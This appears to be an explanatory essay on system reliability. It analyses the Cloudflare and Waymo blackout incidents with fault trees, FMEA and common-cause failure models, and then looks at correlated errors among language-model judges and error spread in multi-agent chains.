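The errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault. The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and only the updated part returned duplicate columns. A query ran every five minutes to generate a new file, and it could run on either part. A bad file brought the network down, and the next good file restored it. If half the cluster had been updated, the chance of six bad files in a row would be 1 in 64, so the network would almost certainly recover at least once in any half-hour. Once the update reached the whole cluster, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

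Cloudflare's public status page also went down. It ran on another company's infrastructure and didn't depend on Cloudflare, so an internal fault could not explain its failure, but an attack on both could. The engineers also knew of a recent series of very large attacks, known as Aisuru, which flooded their targets with traffic. The status page's failure turned out to be a coincidence.

An example with invented numbers shows why the suspicion was reasonable. Suppose the engineers first put the chance of an attack at 20 percent and the chance of an internal fault at 80 percent. Suppose also that the status page would fail in 10 percent of attacks but, by coincidence, in only 1 in 1,000 internal faults. After the page fails, the odds of an attack are 0.2 × 0.1 to 0.8 × 0.001, or 25 to 1, so the engineers should be about 96 percent sure of an attack.

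On the Lion Air flight, one sensor error had looked like several separate failures. Here, two unrelated failures looked like one attack.

Evidence available at the time could have separated the two explanations, though this is much easier to see afterwards. The recoveries followed a five-minute schedule, which suggested looking for something that ran every five minutes, and a list of recent changes would have included the one at 11:05. The team spent part of the first 90 minutes trying to repair Workers KV, where the symptoms had first appeared. By 13:37 it was confident that the feature file was the trigger, and the main repair took less than an hour after that.

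### The last good file and other remedies

On December 5, 2025, a second configuration change disrupted 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company then made resilience its top priority. It already released new software gradually, starting with its own employees, and automatically reversed a release if problems appeared, but configuration changes, such as new feature files, had reached the whole network within seconds and without those checks.

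By May 2026, Cloudflare had made several changes:

- A machine that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, traffic passes through without bot detection.
- Most internal configuration changes go to a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them if its measures of network health get worse.
- A coding rule forbids the shortcut that caused the crash, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks the rules.
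- Staff have backup ways into 18 key services during an outage. More than 200 of them practised using these in April 2026.

Cloudflare says that the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is believable for a file that machines can't read. A file of the right size with wrong contents is harder to catch, because the machines would accept it. Gradual release would help only if the health checks included bot scores. If they covered only server errors, a release that gave every visitor a bot score of zero would pass.

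The remedies also have drawbacks. The company sends out feature files quickly because bots change quickly, so an old file or a slow release gives new bots more time. Letting traffic through when a component fails, called failing open, suits a bot filter better than an access control system. During the outage, Access blocked people it couldn't identify, which kept strangers out but also locked users out of their own applications.

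### Working forward from each component

Engineers who want to find such weaknesses in advance can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the two methods that the rules did not require Boeing to apply to MCAS. For each way a component could fail, they record the effect on users and what would reveal the failure. Three rows for Cloudflare's system might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect on users | What would reveal it |
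|---|---|---|---|
| File builder | Puts duplicate features in the file | Depends on how each proxy handles the file | A count of features before release |
| New proxy | Crashes on an oversized file | Error pages | A jump in server errors within minutes |
| Old proxy | Gives every request a score of zero | Some sites block real visitors | Complaints, or a check on the spread of scores |

Asking what happens if the file is too long, whatever the reason, would have been enough to write these rows without foreseeing the permission change. The third row is perhaps the most valuable because it records a failure that the usual monitoring would miss.

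Many teams then rank the rows. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. With invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate features in the file | 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 |
| Crash of the new proxy | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Zero scores from the old proxy | 5 | 2 | 8 | 80 |

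The objection is that these scores are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A severity of 9 is worse than a 5, but nobody has established that it is 1.8 times as bad. Any other numbers in the same order would carry the same information, so a ranking that depends on which numbers the team chose is a poor basis for spending money. For example, if the team wrote 90 instead of 9 for the worst severity, the crash would score 360 and move ahead of the zero scores, though nothing about the system had changed.

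People who use the product of the scores defend it as a quick way to start a discussion. Sorting the rows by severity and then discussing the other two columns works just as well, and it avoids arithmetic that isn't valid for these scores. A company with real data can multiply a failure's yearly rate by its cost, because both are true quantities.

FMEA also normally covers one failure at a time. The Cloudflare outage required a combination of a bad file, machines that could not process it, and a release that sent it to the whole network at once.

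### Working backward from the outage

Fault tree analysis handles combinations. The outcome to avoid is called the top event, and gates connect it to its possible causes. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and an event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. With Cloudflare's later remedies in place, a small tree looks like this:

- Worldwide errors from a bad feature file (AND)
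  - The system produces a bad file (OR)
    - The file contains duplicate features
    - The file has some other defect
  - The machines fail to reject it and keep the last good file
  - The gradual release fails to stop it

A cut set is a set of events that together produce the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, each containing one kind of bad file and the failure of both barriers. In November 2025 neither barrier existed, so the duplicate features formed a cut set on their own. Engineers look first for cut sets with a single event, because nothing else has to go wrong.

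For independent events, the probabilities under an AND gate multiply. Under an OR gate with inputs a and b, the probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If duplicates have a 10 percent chance of occurring in a year and other defects 11 percent, the chance of a bad file is 1 − 0.90 × 0.89, or about 0.2. Suppose that each barrier has a 0.1 chance of failing when a bad file arrives. All these figures are invented, but they show what the barriers contribute:

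| Barriers | Calculation | Yearly chance of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.002 |

The first barrier removes 18 percentage points of risk and the second removes 1.8. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, so it would greatly underestimate the remaining risk if they tend to fail together. A tree also leaves out any hazard that the people who built it didn't think of.

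Birnbaum importance measures how strongly the top event depends on one of the events below it:

importance of event i = P(top event, if i happens) − P(top event, if i does not happen)

If the system is certain to produce a bad file, the chance of an outage is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Without a bad file it is zero, so the bad file has an importance of 0.01. If one barrier is certain to fail, the chance of an outage is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. It is zero if that barrier is certain to work, so each barrier has an importance of 0.02. Taking one percentage point off a barrier's failure rate therefore lowers the chance of an outage twice as much as taking one point off the chance of a bad file.

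Halving any of the three probabilities halves the chance of an outage, so the barriers don't necessarily warrant twice the money. Preventing half of all bad files may be cheaper than making a barrier twice as reliable. Importance also depends on the rest of the system. Before Cloudflare had gradual release, the importance of rejecting a bad file would have been 0.2, ten times higher.

### How far to trust the result

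Engineers developed fault trees for missile systems in the early 1960s, but studies of nuclear reactor risk made the method famous. The best known, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), estimated how often American reactors would have serious accidents. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which proposes numerical risk models for AI, takes WASH-1400 as a precedent and expects its own first estimates to be imperfect too.

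The same criticism applies to the small tree above. If each barrier's failure rate might be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, the yearly chance of an outage is between 0.00018 and 0.018. Tenfold uncertainty about each barrier becomes hundredfold uncertainty about the result, which the single figure of 0.002 doesn't show. The comparison between one barrier and two is more reliable, because adding a second independent barrier lowers the chance of an outage anywhere in that range.

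### Uncertain detectors in a repair pipeline

Failure rates can vary even more widely for learned components. *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2025) simulates the effect of this variation on a system that finds and repairs security flaws in software. A classifier flags code that looks vulnerable, an AI fixer tries to repair it, and the classifier checks the result. The uncertain quantity is the classifier's recall, the share of vulnerable code it flags.

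The researchers collected 2,227 recall values from 116 publications on AI detectors. The values ranged from 0.06 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.75. To avoid guessing the shape of the distribution, they used a probability box, which covers every distribution with a given minimum, maximum and mean. They then ran 100,000 simulated pieces of code through the pipeline, using the lower and upper bounds on recall.

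The pipeline repairs a flaw only if the classifier flags it and the fixer succeeds, so:

overall repair rate = recall × fixer's success rate

The last column below gives the simulated ranges, and the middle one follows from the formula:

| Fixer's success rate | Overall repair rate at mean recall | Simulated range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.030 to 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.042 to 0.700 |
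| 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.054 to 0.900 |
| 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.060 to 1.000 |

A perfect fixer still can't repair what the classifier doesn't send it. But the ranges are only bounds and don't show which values are likely. The bottom of each range requires a detector as bad as the worst of the 2,227 results, and few companies would choose one that bad.

Mezzi and colleagues applied this to AIBugHunter, a real tool whose developers had tested its detector and fixer only separately. Given 879 pieces of vulnerable code, a detector with a recall of 0.86 flags 756, and a fixer with a success rate of 0.44 repairs 333 of those, so the combined estimate is 0.38. The paper contrasts a possible low of 0.03 with 0.44, which is the success rate of the fixer alone. The paper's upper bound of 0.47 is higher than the formula allows, probably because of random variation in the simulation.

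The final check can also create false assurance. If a classifier with a recall of 0.75 scans 1,000 vulnerable pieces of code, it flags 750 and misses 250. A fixer that succeeds half the time leaves 375 of the flagged pieces vulnerable. The final check, with the same recall, catches 281 of these, and the other 94 pass as repaired. In all, 344 pieces remain vulnerable without any warning, 1.375 times the number the classifier missed at first.

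The paper gives a range of only 1.000 to 1.030 for this ratio when the fixer succeeds half the time. But its formula gives 1.375 at the mean recall, so the published range seems to reflect only the two extreme values of recall. At a recall of 0.06 the classifier flags so little that the check has few failures to miss, and at 1.00 it misses nothing. The ratio can be higher between these extremes, so anyone who propagates a range through a system should also test values inside it.

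In a second simulation, the share of vulnerable code could differ between testing and use. The researchers assumed that the fixer had a success rate of 0.9 and that the classifier had a recall of at least 0.7 and was equally good at recognizing sound code. The overall repair rate ranged from 0.63 to 0.90 when the share stayed constant, but from 0.446 to 0.787 when it could change. Raising the classifier's minimum performance to 0.9 narrowed the second range to between 0.779 and 0.874, so a buyer would learn more from a classifier's worst plausible performance than from its average.

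The simulation has not yet had a test on a working pipeline, and it assumes that a repair never damages sound code.

### The outages of November 2026

Whether security repairs damage working systems became a public question in November 2026, when four large American organisations had outages within six days. AI models had been finding software flaws at great speed, and companies were hurrying to patch them. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. The causes that the organisations themselves gave are more varied:

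| Outage | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 12 | A hidden software defect that appeared under heavy load |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), November 13 | Incompatible routers and a flood of messages |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | An internal software bug |
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | A problem during scheduled routine maintenance |

The Microsoft outage is the best documented, and it resembles an AND gate. Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the affected servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Without the defect, the system could have handled all three at once. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the defect came from a server fix Microsoft released in July. At the height of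 the outage, more than four in five of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on less powerful machines. A Microsoft executive said that AI tooling had not caused the outage.

The FAA's outage halted departures across the country for almost five hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the conflict worse. *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* (Airways) reports that the transportation secretary also blamed inadequate monitoring of the network. These findings don't suggest that a hurried security patch caused the outage.

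The evidence linking patches to the outages at the banks and the NSA is second-hand. Stanciuc cites a newspaper report in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner made the same connection on the record in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Publicly, the NSA mentions only maintenance. Maintenance can include patching, and a bad patch can introduce a bug, so the public explanations are compatible with the claim but don't confirm it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the outages had different causes, according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026).

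People tend to look for one cause when several failures happen close together, as Cloudflare's engineers did when their status page went down. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year. But Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, adds that the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Unusually many people noticed the failures that week, but this is weak evidence that they were connected.

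Hurried security work can cause an outage. Cloudflare's second failure, on December 5, 2025, began when staff changed a security tool while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular software framework. No federal agency has published a joint examination of the November 2026 outages that would show whether hurried security work caused them too.

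## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: many uncertain cars and few people to ask

The Cloudflare fault tree gave a low risk only because it treated the two barriers as independent. A company that runs many identical cars can make a similar assumption when it decides how many people to keep on hand to help them. Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could cross a dark intersection on their own, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. That evening the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting.

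### What happened on the streets

The utility said the outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive. The fullest account of what the cars did is a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for human help rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

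The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to move it. Waymo says the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, probably confused stops with cars when it later wrote that over 1,500 cars had stalled.

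*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo blocked its route. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because its cars were still on the street. The city says its records miss many incidents and can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

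### Waymo's explanation and the critics

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests to staff created a backlog and delayed the answers. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Some experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone connection between cars and staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

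Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules guaranteeing backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Both said companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

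In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that the way a company sorts and assigns requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from that evening show some Waymos blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until someone frees the one in front.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, or less than an hour for 70 people. So perhaps answers took much longer, few of the staff were available for San Francisco, the queue worked badly, or there were many requests about other things. It is hard to tell because Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help. The six other companies covered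 in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, don't publish this either.

### Why a safeguard for one car can fail for a fleet

The number of people that a fleet keeps busy is:

staff kept busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. With invented request rates, the result is:

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
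|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | One every two hours | Six an hour |
| Requests per hour, whole fleet | 500 | 6,000 |
| Staff kept busy | About 4 | 50 |

A company with ten staff on duty can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, if requests arrive at random, only about 1 in 90 will have to wait, according to the usual queueing formula. In the blackout, the backlog grows by 4,800 requests an hour.

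That rate applies only at the start, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. After about ten minutes, half the fleet has stopped. The queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still driving, because they send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as staff can answer. The other 800 cars are stopped, each for about 40 minutes.

Ten people can serve 1,000 cars only because the cars normally need help at different times. In a blackout, many need it at once. A test with one car would not reveal this problem, because even if engineers drove it to a dark intersection a hundred times, someone would answer its request within seconds each time.

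The delay can then cause more delays, because a stationary car holds up the traffic behind it, which can include other driverless cars that then need help too. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the emergency hotline. The surge that left cars stationary therefore also delayed firefighters who needed them moved.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

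The blackout was a common cause of uncertainty for many cars at once. It also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so from about 3 p.m. the company was calling cars back.

Engineers often protect a system with redundant channels, meaning two or more components that can each do the job alone. If each of two channels fails with probability 0.01, and they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The beta-factor model corrects this for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures hit all the channels together and that the rest are independent. For two channels that each fail with probability p:

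P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If 10 percent of failures are shared, the result is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. That is 11 times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part. The table shows other values of β, with p still at 0.01:

| Shared failures (β) | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
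| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

When 10 percent of failures are shared, adding a third channel barely reduces the risk, whereas halving the shared fraction would nearly halve it. Two channels are still about nine times safer than one, so redundancy is worth having even when it reduces risk far less than it would if failures were independent.

β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare, which leaves little data, and because a single number has to cover everything the channels share, from the power supply to the people who maintain them. β can also change with conditions. Waymo's cars presumably need help almost independently of one another on a normal afternoon but almost all at once in a blackout, so an average of the two would be a poor basis for deciding how many staff to employ.

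Channels can fail together even if they have no part or defect in common, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let q be the chance that a program fails on a particular input, and p the average of q over all inputs. If two programs have the same q for each input and are otherwise independent:

P(both fail) = p² + variance of q

Suppose 10 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 10 percent of the hard inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 percent of all inputs. If the programs fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 1 percent of those, or 0.1 percent of all inputs. That is ten times the rate if failures were independent across all inputs.

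The same reasoning applies when one AI model checks another. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a second model misses a tenth of those errors at random. On average, one wrong answer gets through. But if both models have learned the misconception behind five of the errors, the checker misses all five and a tenth of the other five, so an average of 5.5 wrong answers get through. In a test on errors it doesn't share, the checker would still miss only a tenth.

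### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each independently write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Engineers hope that different teams will make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that hope. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson put them through a million tests. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that any reliability estimate for a multi-version system has to include dependent errors.

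Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment shows that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures, though one experiment on one program can't show how strongly failures will be linked in another. A possible reason for linked failures, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), is that programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. If two of three teams do so, their programs outvote the correct one.

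Engineers also can't easily prove by testing that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10 billion runs. Engineers would need about 30 billion runs without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher.

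People used to object to N-version programming because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, and people are trying the idea again. But the extra versions are useful only if the models that write them make different mistakes.

### Errors that language models share

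Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
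| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats. It matters for a system that accepts an answer when two models agree, because the system will treat a wrong answer that both models choose as confirmed.

Kim and colleagues also had some of the models judge the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

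In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had ranked people independently and at random. Some of that gap is harmless, because sensible employers should agree that certain applicants don't suit the job.

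Panels of models have the same trouble. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence would predict fewer than one. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation r:

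effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges come to 2.18 effective votes. The formula has a ceiling of 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The judges seem to have shared a bias as well as difficulty with hard items. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the mistakes were incorrect answers of "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5 percent of items.

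Both studies may overstate the problem somewhat, because they compare models with an answer key that can be wrong. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer counts as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 51 items versus fewer than one.

### How much diversity helps

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In the leaderboard data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture raised this rate by about 8 points. Two models on Helm from different developers, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

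Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often. The benefit of a second opinion may therefore shrink as models improve, at least on questions like these. This is no reason to prefer weak models, since they make more errors overall.

Different models also share the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of an ambiguous specification as one reason that versions written by human programmers failed together. Twelve models given the same unclear instruction could all misread it, and changing the model or the programming language wouldn't make the instruction clearer.

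A check that uses a different method, like the heat sensor in the warehouse, should help more. For code, the system can run the program on cases with known results instead of asking another model to read it. Different methods can still fail for the same reason. A power cut disables a camera and a heat sensor on the same circuit, and if a model misread the task when it wrote the code, any tests it writes may repeat the mistake.

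Correlated checks can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work by Hatton, which argued that several versions can improve reliability even without independence. A company should therefore estimate the benefit of a checker from the errors it actually missed, rather than by multiplying two error rates.

### Asking for help or acting alone

The longer an answer will take, the less readily a car should request help. Suppose a mistake at an intersection does as much harm as 10,000 minutes of delay, and that staff would always prevent it. If an answer takes 30 seconds, a request is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 20,000. If it takes 40 minutes, as in the invented blackout, the chance has to be above 1 in 250. A car that still uses the 1 in 20,000 threshold in the blackout will request help far too often.

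A car that stops to ask for remote help delays itself, lengthens the queue for other cars, and may block an ambulance. But crossing without help is probably riskier in a blackout, when traffic is disorderly and pedestrians cross where they can. Remote workers also make mistakes. In an incident that the NTSB investigated, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

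Waiting would cause much less disruption if the cars pulled over. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback state should include a minimum standard, and that a car that pauses in an active lane when a human driver wouldn't may not count as fully self-driving. But finding a place to pull over is harder in the gridlock that a blackout causes.

Waymo's main remedy was to let staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives all the cars there information that many would otherwise request individually. An alert also warns the company when requests about dead signals spike, so that it can act before the queue gets long. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had introduced a way to rank urgent problems, but it wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

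Marking a region reduces the load on staff, but if the mark is wrong, or the right response differs at some intersections, many cars can make the same mistake together. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the dead signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because of problems at manually controlled intersections.

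California has responded mainly with new rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The CPUC has not yet decided what to change in its own rules in response to the blackout. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers permits, exemptions and airports but has no section on the blackout.

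Legislators also considered requiring a fixed ratio of remote workers to cars. An early draft of a state bill, SB 1246, required one worker for every three cars, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and an amendment loosened this to one for every five. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help. The queueing example supports this objection, since one worker for every three cars would mean 333 people for a fleet that needs 50 even in the blackout. But a regulator can check a ratio without knowing the request rate, which companies keep secret.

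The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), mentions no ratio. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous help sessions. That requirement would prevent a jammed connection but wouldn't shorten a queue for staff.

A company can also reduce demand by taking cars off the road before it rises. Waymo followed the forecast and cut its fleet before a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on November 18, 2026, then paused service at about 11 a.m. that day. At least two cars still got stuck, one blocking a flooded intersection, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Cutting the fleet early is possible for storms, which are forecast days ahead, but not for a substation fire, which comes without warning.

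## Chains of language-model agents: measuring how errors spread

Researchers can cheaply rerun a chain of language-model agents with one detail changed, which nobody can do with the San Francisco blackout. An agent is a language model that carries out part of a task, often with tools such as a search engine, and passes its result on. A company might have one agent collect figures from a financial filing, a second calculate growth rates, a third write a report and a fourth review it. An error by the first agent can reach the report even if the others do their own work correctly. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn companies that testing each agent separately can't establish that a group of them is safe.

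The main experimental method is fault injection. Researchers insert a known error at a chosen point, run the system, and record what each later agent does with it.

### Do long chains have to fail?

A common argument holds that long chains of steps will almost certainly fail. If each step has a 2 percent chance of an error, and the task succeeds only if every step does, the chance of success after n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 36 percent after 50 steps.

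The argument assumes that no later step ever corrects an error. Suppose instead that a step goes wrong 2 percent of the time after a correct input and 90 percent of the time after a wrong one, so it repairs one wrong input in ten. If e is the chance that the work is wrong after one step, the chance after the next step is:

e(next) = 0.02 × (1 − e) + 0.9 × e

| Steps | Chance of error, no correction | Chance of error, one in ten corrected |
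|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |
| 200 | 98% | 17% |

With correction, the error rate levels off once repairs balance new errors. If a is the chance of a new error and c the chance of repairing an old one, the limit is a / (a + c), here 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17 percent. Doubling c or halving a lowers the limit to about 9 percent.

Some errors cannot be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. If 1 step in 1,000 makes such an error, the chance of at least one is 5 percent after 50 steps and 63 percent after 1,000. The pessimistic argument therefore holds only for irreversible errors, as long as agents do correct one another's other errors.

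In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. One possible explanation is that later agents removed doubtful claims, including some true ones.

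A chain of three agents is short. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. If each step had a 2 percent chance of introducing an error and agents never corrected any, about 4 percent of runs that long would succeed. But LongRCA contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure the success rate. A fair test would need the success rate at several run lengths and the share of errors that agents corrected.

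### Errors that change form

In the opening example, every wrong input is equally easy to repair. Singh and Pawar (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Snowball* that repair gets harder with each handoff. They built the four-agent financial pipeline described above and inserted 346 wrong figures into the first agent's output, across 140 questions about company filings. In their illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 percent rise from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the report.

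GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the correct figures, flagged 72 percent of the errors in the first agent's output but only 51 percent in the last agent's. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as they turn from figures into prose. This is plausible, since an auditor has to recover the two numbers behind a growth rate before checking it. But some of the decline may be due to errors that were no longer in the text. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, 92 percent of the errors were still present after the analyst, 66 percent after the writer and 61 percent in the final report.

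That experiment also compared two places for the same automatic check of the figures:

| Where the check ran | Errors that survived in the final report | Quality rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent only | 58.4% | 4.44 |
| After every handoff | 16.2% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar take this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison is uneven, though, because the final check could only detect errors, while the checks between agents also passed on corrections. A final check that sent faulty reports back for revision might do much better. The quality rating was lower because, in a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one.

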